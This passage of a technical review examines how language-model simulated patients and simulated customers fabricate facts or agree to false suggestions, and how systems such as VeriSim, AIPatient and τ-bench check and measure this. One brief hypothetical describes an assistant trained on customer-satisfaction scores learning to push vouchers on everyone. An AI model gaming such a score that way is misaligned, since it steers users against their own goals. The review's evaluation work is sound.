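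The examiner in *ClinDEF* instead writes a plausible result when it lacks data, and reports tests unrelated to the disease as normal. This keeps the consultation moving, but the doctor can't tell a recorded normal result from an invented one.

### Querying a database of facts

Selection is more reliable if each fact has a fixed place in a database. AIPatient, the system described by Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated patient systems are intelligent when powered by large language model-based AI*, works this way. It uses de-identified hospital records from MIMIC-III, a US research database, and divides the work among six components, each based on a language model. It answers a question in four stages:

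1. **Build the graph.** Before any interview, a model extracts symptoms, allergies, medical history and other items from the notes. The system stores them in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the relations between them.
2. **Query it.** The system identifies the relevant part of the graph and translates the student's question into Cypher, a query language for graph databases.
3. **Check the result.** The system reasons about what it has retrieved in the context of the conversation, to reduce hallucinations.
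4. **Rewrite it.** A model turns the result into everyday language that suits the patient's personality. The system also updates a summary of the conversation for later questions.

For the man with the cough, looking up the question about chest pain in the record should return an entry marking chest pain as absent, and looking up the question about medicines should return metformin. The model that writes the final reply then has a specific fact to express, so it has less need to guess what a patient with pneumonia would say.

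Yu and colleagues measured how often versions of the system answered questions about the records correctly. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, produced the best results.

| Version | Overall | Symptoms | Medical history | Family and social history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph and no multi-step workflow | 68.9% | 64.3% | 53.5% | 13.3% |
| Graph, with query writing only | 82.6% | 88.8% | 25.8% | 60.0% |
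| The same, with worked examples in the prompt | 92.9% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 82.2% |
| Full system | 94.2% | 91.2% | 87.1% | 85.6% |

The full system's overall accuracy is higher than its accuracy in any category shown because the overall figure includes easier facts, such as allergies and vital signs, which nearly every version answered correctly. Adding the graph raised overall accuracy by about 14 points, and adding worked examples raised it by another 10. The remaining components added only about one point overall but 18 points for medical history.

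Without worked examples, the graph roughly halved accuracy on medical history, from 53.5% to 25.8%. One likely reason is that a query can fail even when the fact is in the database. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 55.5% overall in the full system, which Yu and colleagues link to its difficulty with writing queries. Claude 4 Opus scored 90.8%, so a newer model didn't automatically do better. Accuracy also depends on the type of record, and the best version reached 81.0% on a separate set of cancer notes.

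### What an empty result means

These results don't show how often the system gives a false yes, because Yu and colleagues break them down by type of fact, not by whether the record contains the fact, rules it out or doesn't mention it. A system could retrieve recorded symptoms very accurately and still answer wrongly when asked about the swollen ankles.

A query about the ankles may return nothing for at least three reasons: the original record may not mention them, the model that built the graph may have missed the entry, or the query may have failed. Models do make errors when building the graph. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the models tested, had an F1 score of 0.89 at extracting items, while GPT-4o scored 0.75.

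Treating every empty result as "no" can cause hallucinated agreement. Suppose the extraction missed the man's metformin. When the student asks, "So no regular medicines?", the query finds nothing and the man answers, "No, none." He has agreed to a false suggestion even though every later stage worked correctly. The system needs to distinguish a medication list that is complete but empty from one it failed to fill.

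Negative entries need similar care. If the extraction turns "no chest pain" into a node labelled "chest pain", the database will support the claim that the record rules out. The extraction prompt in *MentalHospital* guards against this by instructing the model to retain negative information, keep independent facts separate and stay close to the original wording. A developer could also have a person check the negative entries before the first interview, since one error could affect every student who asks about that symptom.

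### Keeping the facts while sounding natural

A model can lose facts when it turns a database result into speech. Yu and colleagues tested 32 groups of personalities and found a median data loss of 2% and a maximum of 5.9%. Neither personality nor rewording the questions significantly affected overall accuracy, but rewording did affect answers about medical history.

Twenty medical students also interviewed both the system and human actors by text, without being told which was which. The students rated the system's emotional realism at 4.37 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for the actors. They also rated the system slightly higher for following the case script without contradictions, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some students complained that its replies were too long and that it handled unusual questions poorly.

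This suggests that querying a database doesn't have to make a patient sound mechanical. The human patients were ten trained volunteers without a medical background, so a comparison with professional actors would be stronger. The script ratings are also weak evidence about false yeses, because a student can notice conflicting answers but has no reason to doubt an invented symptom that the patient reports consistently.

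Du, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution*, argue that retrieving the right facts is not enough to make a model speak as a standardised patient should. Their system retrieves relevant passages from the record and keeps a library of good replies from earlier simulations. When a doctor asks a new question, the system finds similar questions in the library and shows the model how a simulated patient answered them.

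The system scored 0.88 out of 1 for faithfulness, compared with 0.74 for a method with two example dialogues in the prompt. It also scored slightly higher for relevance, 0.76 against 0.73, so the gain in faithfulness did not come from avoiding questions. But the faithfulness score covers both whether the record supports the answer and whether the answer follows the rules for standardised patients, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fewer invented facts. The results are from 2024, and the size of the gain may differ with current models.

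The library also creates a risk, because its replies come from other cases. If a stored patient with pneumonia describes sharp chest pain, the model might copy the pain along with the manner of speaking. Du and colleagues store the relevant record with each reply, which should help the model trace the reply's facts to their source. A test for this risk would use pairs of patients with the same disease but different symptoms.

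### Replies that carry their evidence

*MentalHospital* also requires the model playing the patient to return each reply in a structured format with three parts: visible behaviour, spoken words, and the record entries it used, copied word for word. This makes it easier to trace a reply back to the record, and a simple program could detect an invented entry by searching the record for the same text.

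A model can still quote a real entry from the record when it wrongly agrees. An exact quote shows that the entry exists, but not that it supports the reply. The invented examples below show the difference.

| The man's reply | Entry cited | In the record? | Supports the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I take metformin." | "Takes metformin" | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes, my ankles are a bit swollen." | "Ankle swelling" | No | No, because the entry is invented |
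| "Yes, my ankles are a bit swollen." | "Cough and fever for three days" | Yes | No, because it is irrelevant |
| "Yes, it hurts when I breathe in." | "No chest pain" | Yes | No, because it contradicts the reply |

A text search would catch only the invented entry. The false yes about chest pain might look well supported at a glance, because the reply and the citation concern the same symptom. To catch it, a system has to compare what the reply and the citation mean, which it can do only once it has a draft.

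The order of the fields could also matter. In the *MentalHospital* format, the spoken words come before the evidence. A language model writes from beginning to end, so unless it works out the answer in advance, it writes "yes" and then selects an entry to support it. If the evidence came first, the model would already have written "no chest pain" when it began the reply. The prompt from Saley and colleagues places a reasoning field before the patient's answer but doesn't require an exact quotation. Neither paper tests whether the order changes the number of false yeses.

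The format also has evidence fields only for the patient's complaint and mental state, so a true answer about medicines or family history may have no field for its evidence. A checker would reject these true answers if it required a citation for every factual reply, but allowing empty citations would also let false yeses through. A general-purpose simulated patient would need evidence fields for every part of the record that the questioner can ask about.

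A stricter design would choose the answer before writing any speech. The system would retrieve the relevant entries and decide whether they support the suggestion, contradict it or leave it open. The model could then confirm only a supported suggestion, would have to deny a contradicted one, and would follow the case author's policy for an open one. It would then only have to phrase the answer naturally. This would stop the man from confirming swollen ankles just because the student sounded confident, but a mistake in the first decision would lead directly to a wrong reply.

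There is little evidence yet on how much citations help. The comparison of four patients in *MentalHospital* does not isolate the effect of the evidence fields. A direct test would keep the record, memories and behaviour instructions fixed, and compare patients that have no evidence field, an evidence field after the reply, or one before it. It would need to include questions about both recorded and absent symptoms.

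## Checking a drafted reply against a medical vocabulary

Comparing a draft with the record is hard because patients and records use different words. A man whose record lists metformin may call it his "diabetes pill", and a program that searched his reply for "metformin" would reject a true statement. *VeriSim* tries to solve this with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US database of medical terms, their synonyms and the relations between them. *VeriSim* checks each of the simulated patient's replies before it reaches the doctor model. The paper first appeared in April 2026, and a later revision changed how the check works.

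### From draft to reply

In the revised version, a reply goes through six steps:

1. The model playing the patient drafts a reply.
2. The verifier splits the draft into atomic claims.
3. For each claim, it retrieves the five most similar entries from an index of UMLS terms.
4. A language model reads the claim with those entries and judges whether the patient's record supports it.
5. If a claim fails, the patient model rewrites the reply, up to two times.
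6. If the second rewrite also fails, the system sends a neutral fallback reply.

Retrieval works on meaning, not spelling. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and the usual measure of similarity between two such lists, u and v, is

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *VeriSim* sets its cut-off at 0.55, so less similar entries don't count as matches.

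The embeddings come from BioLORD, a model that Remy, Demuynck and Demeester (*BioLORD-2023*, 2023) trained to place each term close to its own definition and far from the definitions of other terms. For example, training pulls "ranitidine" towards a description of a drug often used to treat peptic ulcers and away from the definition of aspirin. The model therefore learns what a drug is for as well as what people call it, which should help it connect "diabetes pill" with metformin. Only about 5% of clinical concepts in the large medical vocabularies have a human-written definition, so Remy and colleagues added 400,000 definitions generated by GPT-3.5.

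A claim can have a high similarity score and still be false for a particular patient. "Swollen ankles" will closely match the UMLS term whether or not the patient has them. *VeriSim* therefore gives the entries a patient-specific flag, which separates facts about this patient from general vocabulary. The entries also carry clinical attributes, such as a drug's class, the condition it treats, or the part of the body a symptom affects. The verifier uses both these attributes and text similarity.

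### Two pills and a pair of ankles

The paper's examples, "blood pressure pill" and "diabetes pill", are similar as text but describe drugs for different conditions. The table applies them to the man with the cough, whose record lists metformin, and adds two claims.

| The man's claim | Closest fact in his record | What the attributes show | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I take a diabetes pill." | Metformin | Metformin treats diabetes | Accept |
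| "I take a blood pressure pill." | Metformin | Metformin treats a different condition | Reject |
| "My ankles are a bit swollen." | None | Nothing in the record concerns his ankles | Reject |
| "I'm on insulin as well." | Metformin | Both drugs treat diabetes | Reject |

The attributes help with the first three claims but mislead on the insulin claim, because insulin and metformin treat the same condition and the man takes only metformin. If the student had asked, "And you're on insulin as well?", a verifier that looked for shared attributes could have accepted a false "yes".

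The ankle claim is easy to reject only because the record has no entry about his ankles. If the record mentioned ankle pain from an old sprain, the recorded pain and the invented swelling would share a body site. SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary included in UMLS, links each finding to a body site, and a terminology server from the standards organisation HL7 (2024) lists both "Ankle pain" and "Swollen ankle" under the ankle region.

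The vocabulary contains the information needed to distinguish ankle swelling from ankle pain. Nictiz's *zwelling van enkelgewricht (bevinding)*, the Dutch entry for swelling of the ankle joint, gives the finding two attributes, a site (the ankle joint) and a type of change (swelling). Ankle pain matches only the site. A verifier could therefore require every attribute of a claim to match, although it would then reject more of the vague descriptions that real patients give.

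Another solution is to check the direction of the relation. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks claims against electronic health records. To check the claim that a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels, the system looks up the patient's recorded drugs and finds nitroprusside. The claim is true because nitroprusside is a kind of vasodilator.

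By the same rule, metformin in the record supports "a diabetes drug", because every patient who takes metformin takes a diabetes drug. It doesn't support "insulin", because neither drug is a kind of the other. Ankle pain supports "trouble with my ankle" but not "a swollen ankle". Negative entries work in the other direction, from the general to the specific. "No chest pain" rules out pain on the left side of the chest, but "no pain on the left side" doesn't rule out pain on the right.

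### What the first version let through

Before any conversation, the original *VeriSim* collected synonyms and variations from UMLS for each of the patient's symptoms, along with associated symptoms, body locations, and things that make the symptom better or worse. During the conversation, a language model compared the whole draft with this material. Its instructions were to allow associated symptoms, such as nausea in a patient with chest pain, and to block "completely unrelated" ones.

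The paper gives sample decisions for a patient with chest pain. "I'm sweating a lot" passes because SNOMED CT includes chest pain accompanied by sweating. "It's worse when I lie down" passes because SNOMED CT also includes chest pain made worse by lying down. "My leg is broken" fails because it is unrelated to chest pain.

This rule allows the false confirmations that a doctor's questions are most likely to produce. A doctor who hears about chest pain will ask about sweating, palpitations and breathlessness, since these help to distinguish a heart attack from a strained muscle. The system collected all three as associated symptoms, so a patient could confirm any of them without having it on record. The check was strictest about unrelated claims, such as a broken leg, which few doctors would ask this patient about.

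A vocabulary lists what can be true of patients in general. Its material on chest pain includes left-sided and right-sided pain, pain that exertion relieves, and pain that coughing worsens. If the record lists only "chest pain", a simulated patient could agree to either side, depending on which the doctor mentions. Both answers would fit the vocabulary, but the choice between them can change the diagnosis.

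The first version also had little provision for recording what a patient does not have. Its sample patient file has fields for age, sex, occupation, symptoms and diagnosis, but none for absent symptoms or medicines. In that format, the man's "no chest pain" would be left out, so the file would not show whether he had chest pain. The verifier's instructions prohibit direct contradictions, but the verifier can't detect a contradiction with a fact it wasn't given.

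The revised version checks each claim separately and uses the patient-specific flag. This should prevent many of these errors, though its own test suggests that some remain.

### The test on 200 claims

The researchers tested the revised verifier on 200 claims. A "positive" here is a fabricated claim.

| | Verifier rejected it | Verifier accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claim | 71 | 8 |
| Supported claim | 5 | 116 |

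The verifier caught 71 of 79 fabrications (90% recall), and 71 of its 76 rejections were correct (93% precision). With only 79 fabrications in the test, the result is compatible with a true miss rate from about 5% to 19%.

The eight misses all shared a drug class or a body site with an entry in the patient's record. They are the same kind of error as the insulin and the swollen ankle above. The first version's weakness is therefore narrower but still present, because a claim can pass by resembling a recorded fact in one respect. Follow-up questions tend to produce such claims. A doctor who learns that a patient takes one blood pressure drug will ask about others, and one who hears about joint pain will ask whether the joint is swollen.

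A 90% average could therefore hide a much lower recall on the suggestions that matter most. For example, if 20 of the 79 fabrications in the existing test shared an attribute with a recorded fact, the verifier could have caught as few as 12 of those 20. To measure recall on these near misses, researchers would need a test set in which every fabricated claim shared an attribute with a recorded fact, alongside supported claims about the same drugs and body sites.

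Precision would probably also be lower in use, because almost 40% of the test claims were fabricated. If only 5% were fabricated, a little under half of the verifier's rejections would be of true claims. Most of these mistakes would only lead to a rewrite. But the first version ran its verifier with the randomness set to zero, which may make it reject the same true claim every time. The patient would then give the fallback reply, and the doctor would not hear about a real symptom.

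### A bare "yes" has no claim in it

All 200 test items were already claims. In a conversation, the system first has to extract the claims, and a reply such as "Yes, a bit" contains none on its own.

The first version's verifier prompt includes the patient's symptoms, the UMLS material and the drafted reply, but not the doctor's question. With only this information, a verifier would have no basis for rejecting such a reply. The revised paper describes extracting claims "from each candidate utterance", meaning the patient's draft. Unless the extraction step also reads the question, the same gap remains, however good the vocabulary is. The simplest remedy is to rewrite the question and answer as one statement before the check, as the earlier section on detection described. A developer could also require the patient to answer in full sentences, though the dialogue would sound less natural.

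Another rule in the first version could make an undetected false yes permanent. The verifier kept a list of what the patient had said and rejected later statements that contradicted it. This is sensible when a patient first says the pain began three days ago and then says it began last month. But if the man has already wrongly confirmed swollen ankles, the verifier would reject a later, correct "my ankles are fine" and the system would ask the model to rewrite it. Checking the record before the conversation history would avoid this, provided that the patient could then take back his earlier answer.

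The first version handled false denials more carefully. If a patient denied a recorded symptom, the verifier checked whether the assigned persona noise justified the denial. For example, a patient could deny drinking at first only if instructed to hide stigmatised behaviour.

### How much the check reduced fabrication

The researchers compared the full system with a patient with no verifier and one whose verifier used a prompt but not UMLS. A separate LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5 in the paper's first version, rated the conversations. The table combines results from both versions, which report the same 24.2% and 17.8% for the weaker systems.

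| Check | Hallucination rate | Realism (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 4.18 |
| Prompt only | 17.8% | 4.11 |
| UMLS, first version | 9.3% | 4.04 |
| UMLS, revised version | 6.7% | 4.05 |

The revised system removed 72% of the hallucinations that the judge found in unchecked patients, compared with 26% for the prompt-only check. The researchers suggest that the prompt-only check did worse because a verifier without the vocabulary seems to accept too much that sounds plausible.

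The gain from checking will vary with the model that drafts the replies. If the patient model seldom fabricates, the verifier has less to remove, but its false alarms would not fall in the same way. With a good enough patient model, most rewrites could replace true replies.

The researchers are also unclear about what information the patient model had. The paper says the record was withheld from the model that writes the replies, but the printed prompt lists the patient's symptoms. The first version says only the verifier was given the diagnosis, but its patient prompt names the diagnosis when forbidding the patient to use the term. This affects how to interpret the 24.2%. A model without the record would have to guess, so a high rate would be unsurprising and the verifier would be compensating for the missing record. A model given the symptoms would be adding to them or overriding them.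 If the prompt also named the diagnosis, it might encourage the model to fill in details of a typical case.

### Why 6.7% is higher than expected

The results of the revised system's two tests are hard to reconcile. If unchecked patients fabricate in 24.2% of replies and the verifier misses 10% of fabrications, about 2.4% of replies should still contain fabrications, but the judge found them in 6.7%.

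Rewrites explain a little of the difference, because a rewritten reply can contain a new fabrication. Let b be the share of drafts that contain a fabrication, m the share of those that the verifier misses, and r the share of all drafts that it rejects. If rewrites are as likely to be wrong as first drafts, and the fallback is always safe, the final rate is

b × m × (1 + r + r²).

If we treat each reply as one claim, the error rates from the 200-claim test give an r of about 0.25 and a final rate of 3.2%. This assumption is pessimistic because the model gets feedback before it rewrites, yet the result still accounts for less than half of the 6.7%.

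It is also unclear what the rates count, because the paper describes them as shares of replies in one place and of conversations in another. In the first version, the raters' questionnaire has one question on whether the patient mentioned a symptom outside the true case, and human raters found no violation in 90.7% of what the paper calls responses. They rated 300 conversations, and 272 out of 300 is 90.7%, which suggests that the figure is a share of conversations.

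Each of the three sample conversations in the first version contains seven patient replies. If errors were independent, the two readings would imply very different patients.

| Reading of the rate | No check (24.2%) | Revised check (6.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies | 86% of conversations contain a fabrication | 38% of conversations contain a fabrication |
| Share of conversations | 3.9% of replies contain a fabrication | 1.0% of replies contain a fabrication |

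A teacher could probably accept a patient who invents something in one interview out of fifteen, but not in more than one out of three. Counting conversations throughout doesn't explain the gap, because the same calculation then predicts that about 2.9% of checked conversations would contain a fabrication, still well below 6.7%.

The judge may account for some of the apparent 6.7% rate. It is a different model from the verifier and may use a different standard for what counts as "supported". If it wrongly flagged about 4% of clean replies, that alone would raise the apparent rate from around 3% to 6.7%. The judge's agreement with human raters on 300 conversations (a kappa of 0.85) does not rule out an error rate that high.

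Or the verifier may perform worse in conversation than in the test. To leave 6.7% of replies with a fabrication, it would have to miss about 22% of fabrications instead of 10%. That would happen if the extraction step lost roughly one fabricated claim in eight before the verifier could judge it, which is quite plausible because a bare "yes" is easy to miss. The published figures can't show which explanation is right. Tracing each fabrication that the judge found back through the system would show whether the extraction step missed it, the verifier accepted it, or the judge was wrong.

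### All fabrication, not just agreement

None of these rates separates fabrications the doctor suggested from those the patient volunteered. In one of the first version's sample conversations, a woman having a panic attack insists that it is a heart attack and adds that her mother had one at 60. The doctor had asked only about numbness and tingling. Her case summary lists symptoms but no family history, so a reader can't tell whether the detail came from her record. If the model invented it, it did so without any suggestion from the doctor, who then ordered heart tests.

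The 72% reduction could therefore come mostly from volunteered fabrications, which should be easier to catch because the patient has to name the symptom to volunteer it. The check might reduce false yeses much less, and the overall rate would still look good.

The rates may also leave out some of the most relevant errors. The first version describes fabrications as symptoms "outside the ground-truth diagnosis", although the judge's prompt supplies the patient's recorded symptoms. The man's phlegm is not in his record, but it would not count as a fabrication under that description because phlegm is a symptom of pneumonia, his diagnosis.

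This matters for *VeriSim*'s main finding. Seven doctor models diagnosed 58.0% to 84.5% of cases correctly when patients were clear, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points when patients were forgetful, anxious or otherwise difficult to interview. *VeriSim* attributes the drop to communication. But if models also fabricate more when they play difficult patients, false facts caused part of the drop. Separate hallucination rates for clear and difficult patients would show how large that part is.

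### A simpler loop

A verifier can catch plain contradictions without a medical vocabulary. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how thoroughly doctor models take a history, breaks each patient's record into short statements such as "Duration: 2 weeks". If a reply conflicts with one of these statements, the system suppresses the reply and adds a warning to the prompt, for example that the record describes a non-smoker. The warning stays for the rest of the conversation, so the model is less likely to repeat the error.

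| Patient | Hallucination rate | Relevance | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.129 | 0.920 | 0.689 |
| With the record as short statements | 0.076 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| With the correction loop as well | 0.049 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

Most of the reduction came from giving the model a clearer record and telling the model to follow it. The correction loop removed about a third of what was left. In *VeriSim*, by contrast, the prompt-only check had little effect, while the vocabulary had a much larger one. The two systems' rates aren't comparable because they use different patients, judges and definitions.

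The loop that Gong and colleagues built is designed to block only replies that conflict with the record, which leaves a large gap. Where the record has no information, the patient may give any plausible answer, so the man could confirm swollen ankles or phlegm without triggering a warning. The researchers list "hallucination-free" simulation among their contributions, but their best result still has a hallucination rate of 0.049. A measure that followed the loop's own rule would not count these false yeses.

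If the record is well organised, a separate check may catch few further contradictions. *Think Like a Doctor* describes each of its patient's answers as a bounded lookup. The patient answers from a profile with labelled fields and reports anything missing as uncertain or unknown. Without a rewriting loop, this patient produced the two contradictions in 265 replies mentioned earlier. The vocabulary is more useful when patients describe loosely what the record states in clinical terms.

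### The cost in realism

Both versions of *VeriSim* made the patient slightly less realistic, by 0.13 or 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Half of that loss was already present with the prompt-only check. A rewrite can remove the small additions that make a person sound natural, and a neutral fallback is likely to sound evasive if the doctor has just asked a simple question. At the error rates from the 200-claim test, and assuming independent attempts, about 1.5% of replies would end in the fallback, so one in every nine or ten seven-reply conversations would include one.

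The small loss in realism may also reflect what the raters looked for. The realism section of the first version's questionnaire covers whether replies sounded human, showed the assigned noise, kept a consistent personality, used authentic language and disclosed facts in a way that suited the persona. An invented symptom that fits the illness would not lower any of these scores and might raise them, because a patient who answers every question fluently sounds more natural than one who hesitates. The check may therefore have lowered the realism scores partly by removing invented symptoms.

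In Gong and colleagues' tests, the scores for humanlike language and thinking rose slightly as hallucinations fell. Their simulated patients were free to improvise wherever the record was silent, so the check rarely had to interrupt them. *VeriSim* requires more of its patients, but losing 0.13 points is a modest drawback if fabrication really falls by almost three quarters. It is still unknown whether false yeses fall by as much.

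## Simulated users with goals and accounts

A user simulator is a model that plays a customer from a record, which typically gives the customer's name and account, what they want from the assistant, and what they will refuse. Like a simulated patient, it can confirm facts that its record contradicts. It can also accept an offer that its goal rules out, which both misinforms the assistant and authorises it to act.

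### A voucher instead of a refund

In an invented example, a customer paid €80 by card for headphones that arrived broken. According to her record, she should accept only a refund to the card, refuse vouchers, and keep the headphones if a refund is impossible. The assistant finds the order, offers a €90 voucher and asks whether to go ahead. The customer says that sounds great, and the assistant issues the voucher.

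Suppose the test compares the shop's database at the end with the state that the customer's goal should have produced.

| The shop's rules | Correct final state | If the customer refuses the voucher | If she accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow refunds and vouchers | €80 back on the card | The assistant refunds the card and passes | The assistant issues the voucher and fails |
| Allow only vouchers | No return | The assistant changes nothing and passes | The assistant issues the voucher and fails |

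In both rows, the assistant offered something the shop allows and acted only after the customer agreed. It fails because of the customer's mistake.

A test that counted satisfied customers would err in the other direction. It would record the voucher as a success, and an assistant that pressed vouchers on everyone would score well. Developers who trained an assistant on that score would teach it to push vouchers too.

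*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same example of the problem, a simulated customer who accepts store credit even though this conflicts with its goal.

### How τ-bench instructs its customers

Much of the research uses τ-bench, a 2024 test in which an assistant serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The assistant can read and change a database and must follow the company's rules. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised both domains and added a third, technical support for a phone company.

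Under the shop's rules, the assistant must list the details of a change to an order and get the customer's explicit agreement before making it. It can modify the items in an order only once, so a customer who agrees by mistake can't always undo the change.

The customer prompt instructs the model to follow its scenario strictly, invent nothing and reveal information gradually. The model should treat anything the scenario omits as unknown or unavailable, which is an open-world assumption. Each scenario has separate fields for what the customer knows, what they don't know and what to do.

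Some goals have several fallbacks. In one scenario, a customer wants to cancel an air purifier from an order that hasn't shipped. If he can't cancel that item alone, he should ask to cancel the whole order, with the refund going to a gift card. If that is impossible too, he should cancel nothing. The shop's rules send refunds for cancelled orders to the original payment method, so unless he paid by gift card, an assistant that follows the rules will offer a cancellation he has to refuse.

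### Giving the customer a phone

In the phone-company domain, the customer model has a simulated phone, with 15 tools that read its state and 15 that change it. In one published conversation, the customer has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. When the assistant asks about airplane mode, the customer model calls a tool and reports that it is on. The prompt requires it to base such answers on the tools' results. If the assistant had suggested, "So airplane mode is off?", the customer model could have checked with a tool instead of guessing.

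This resembles querying a database of a patient's facts, but the phone's state also changes during the conversation. Once the customer turns airplane mode off, the next check shows it as off, so the record stays up to date, unlike the one in *CP-Env*.

Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the assistant. They counted an error by the simulated customer as critical if it prevented the assistant from completing the task.

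| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 20 (40%) |
| Phone company | 50 | 3 (6%) | 8 (16%) |

The researchers credit the phone and its tools for the lower rates. The fall in total errors is too large to be chance, but the difference between three critical errors and six could be. The goals also differ, since most of the phone company's customers just want their phone to work and so have fewer preferences to violate. One customer is willing to buy more data but doesn't want a different plan. If the assistant offers a different plan, the model can't tell from the phone's readings that it should refuse.

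### Which errors are agreement

The annotators sorted the errors into four types, none of which corresponds exactly to hallucinated agreement.

| Type of error | Airline | Retail | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules for taking turns | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Ended the conversation too early | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Missed a constraint | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Invented or misstated a detail | 15 | 2 | 0 |

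An early ending can look like agreement. In a retail example, the customer confirmed a change to the order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the assistant could make the change. The customer was right to confirm but should have waited to end the conversation. All eight phone-company errors were also early endings, in which the customer said it had been transferred to a human before the assistant had made the transfer.

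Simulated users miss some constraints by agreeing with the assistant. One airline customer had instructions to ask for a human if the original outbound flight was unavailable. When the assistant said the flight was unavailable and offered to search for others, the customer answered, "Yes, please go ahead", instead of asking for a human. Other missed constraints are omissions, such as when a shopper does not ask for an alternative to a colour that is out of stock. An invented detail could come from the assistant's suggestion or from the customer unprompted.

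If every missed constraint and invented detail were hallucinated agreement, it would account for 26 of the 47 airline errors, six of the 20 retail errors and none of the phone-company errors. The true airline and retail numbers are probably lower.

In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct count. They used the retail tasks in τ³-bench, a corrected version of τ²-bench, and had an LLM judge look for 12 kinds of error, including "ungrounded confirmation". The table gives the rates of three of these errors for four designs.

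| Simulated customer | Ungrounded confirmation | Constraint violation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 8.0% | 44.8% | 16.1% |
| With a verification step | 7.4% | 42.8% | 15.2% |
| With the goal tracking that Mehri and colleagues designed | 6.5% | 39.3% | 25.2% |
| ARGUS | 4.9% | 21.7% | 11.5% |

Even the 8.0% may leave out the clearest cases, such as a customer who accepts a voucher against her instructions. She has violated a constraint, so the judge could have counted her in the second column instead. That column doesn't measure agreement either, because it probably includes other violations, like revealing information too early.

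Several later prompt changes address conversations that end too early. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tells the customer that giving consent does not complete the task and to wait for the assistant to report the outcome. *GLM-5* (2026) adds an example of when to declare a transfer. These instructions should prevent errors like the eight in the phone-company domain, but they wouldn't stop a customer from accepting the voucher. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which adds a bank, uses explicit rules for parts of the customer's side of the conversation and leaves the rest to the model. Such a rule could specify in advance how the customer responds to a tempting offer.

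### Tracking the goal from turn to turn

In an early remedy, *DuetSim* by Luo, Tang and colleagues (2024), one language model writes the customer's message and another verifies it. They report that the replies were varied and accurate, and that people preferred them. *VeriSim* checks simulated patients in a similar way, but also uses a medical vocabulary.

Mehri and colleagues instead keep a running account of the goal. A language model first splits the goal into parts of five types, and a model updates the status of each part after every turn.

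| Type of part | Example | How its status changes |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Lives in New York | Starts as aligned and becomes misaligned for good after one contradiction |
| Policy | Reveals little about herself | The same |
| Preference | Prefers the cheapest flight | Starts as misaligned and becomes aligned once the customer expresses it |
| Task | Book a flight | Moves from incomplete to attempted or complete |
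| Requirement | Add one checked bag | The same |

If this method classifies "accept only a refund" as a policy, wrongly accepting the voucher once marks the constraint as misaligned for the rest of the conversation. If it classifies the constraint as a preference, the constraint becomes aligned as soon as the customer asks for a refund, and no published rule reverses this if the customer later accepts a voucher. GPT-4o put about 92% of parts in the right category, so some constraints will be misclassified.

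The researchers used the tracker in three stages. First, they showed the simulated customer the current status of its goal before each reply. Then they trained smaller models on the resulting conversations, which included written reasoning about the goal. Finally, they trained those models again with rewards for staying aligned with the goal. The table gives the average success rate over the five types of part. The hotel and restaurant goals come from MultiWOZ Challenge, a harder version of an older set of booking tasks.

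| Model playing the customer | Airline | Retail | MultiWOZ Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 81.8% | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| The same, shown its goal status | 87.2% | 85.8% | 71.6% |
| The same, after both stages of training | 91.2% | 85.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt only | 90.6% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

Training brought the small model's average scores close to those of a model almost nine times its size. But it still did poorly on policies, the rules about how the customer should behave. In retail, it followed only 47.4% of them, up from 36.8%. The policy scores are also less certain, because human annotators agreed with the automatic tracker on 72.7% of policy statuses, compared with 85.7% overall. Some of the gain from training may come from learning behavior that the tracker scores well, since the same tracking method produced both the training rewards and the final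 scores.

Zheng and colleagues got less favourable results. In their tests, goal tracking reduced constraint violations a little but made hallucinations more common. It helped the smallest model and hurt the largest, at least in retail. They argue that a model can garble its goal status when it rewrites all of it as free text.

ARGUS keeps a stack of pending tasks, and before each reply the model can only add a task, remove the top one, modify one or leave the stack alone. It then writes the reply with the stack in view. When the assistant offers a voucher, the task "get a refund to the card" should stay on top because a voucher doesn't satisfy it. This design roughly halved constraint violations, though they still occurred in more than a fifth of conversations.

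### Testing suggestions directly

Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, varied only how the assistant replied. Their simulated customers had 500 goals, each taking 11 to 38 steps, with ordered options such as trying one train after another and taking a taxi if every train was full. A customer succeeded only if it led the assistant through every step in the right order with the right details.

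One version of the assistant restated each attempt. A second version did the same but, after a failure, also suggested one or two alternatives that were not in the goal. With Qwen3 235B as the customer, success fell only slightly, from 92.8% with the first version to 90.0% with the second. It fell to 62.8% when the assistant only named the task that had succeeded or failed, because the customer lost track of what it had tried.

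In this test, forgetting caused many more failures than temptation. But the customer's goals specified exactly what to try next, and the suggested alternatives had no particular advantage. A more tempting alternative would be a €90 voucher instead of an €80 refund.

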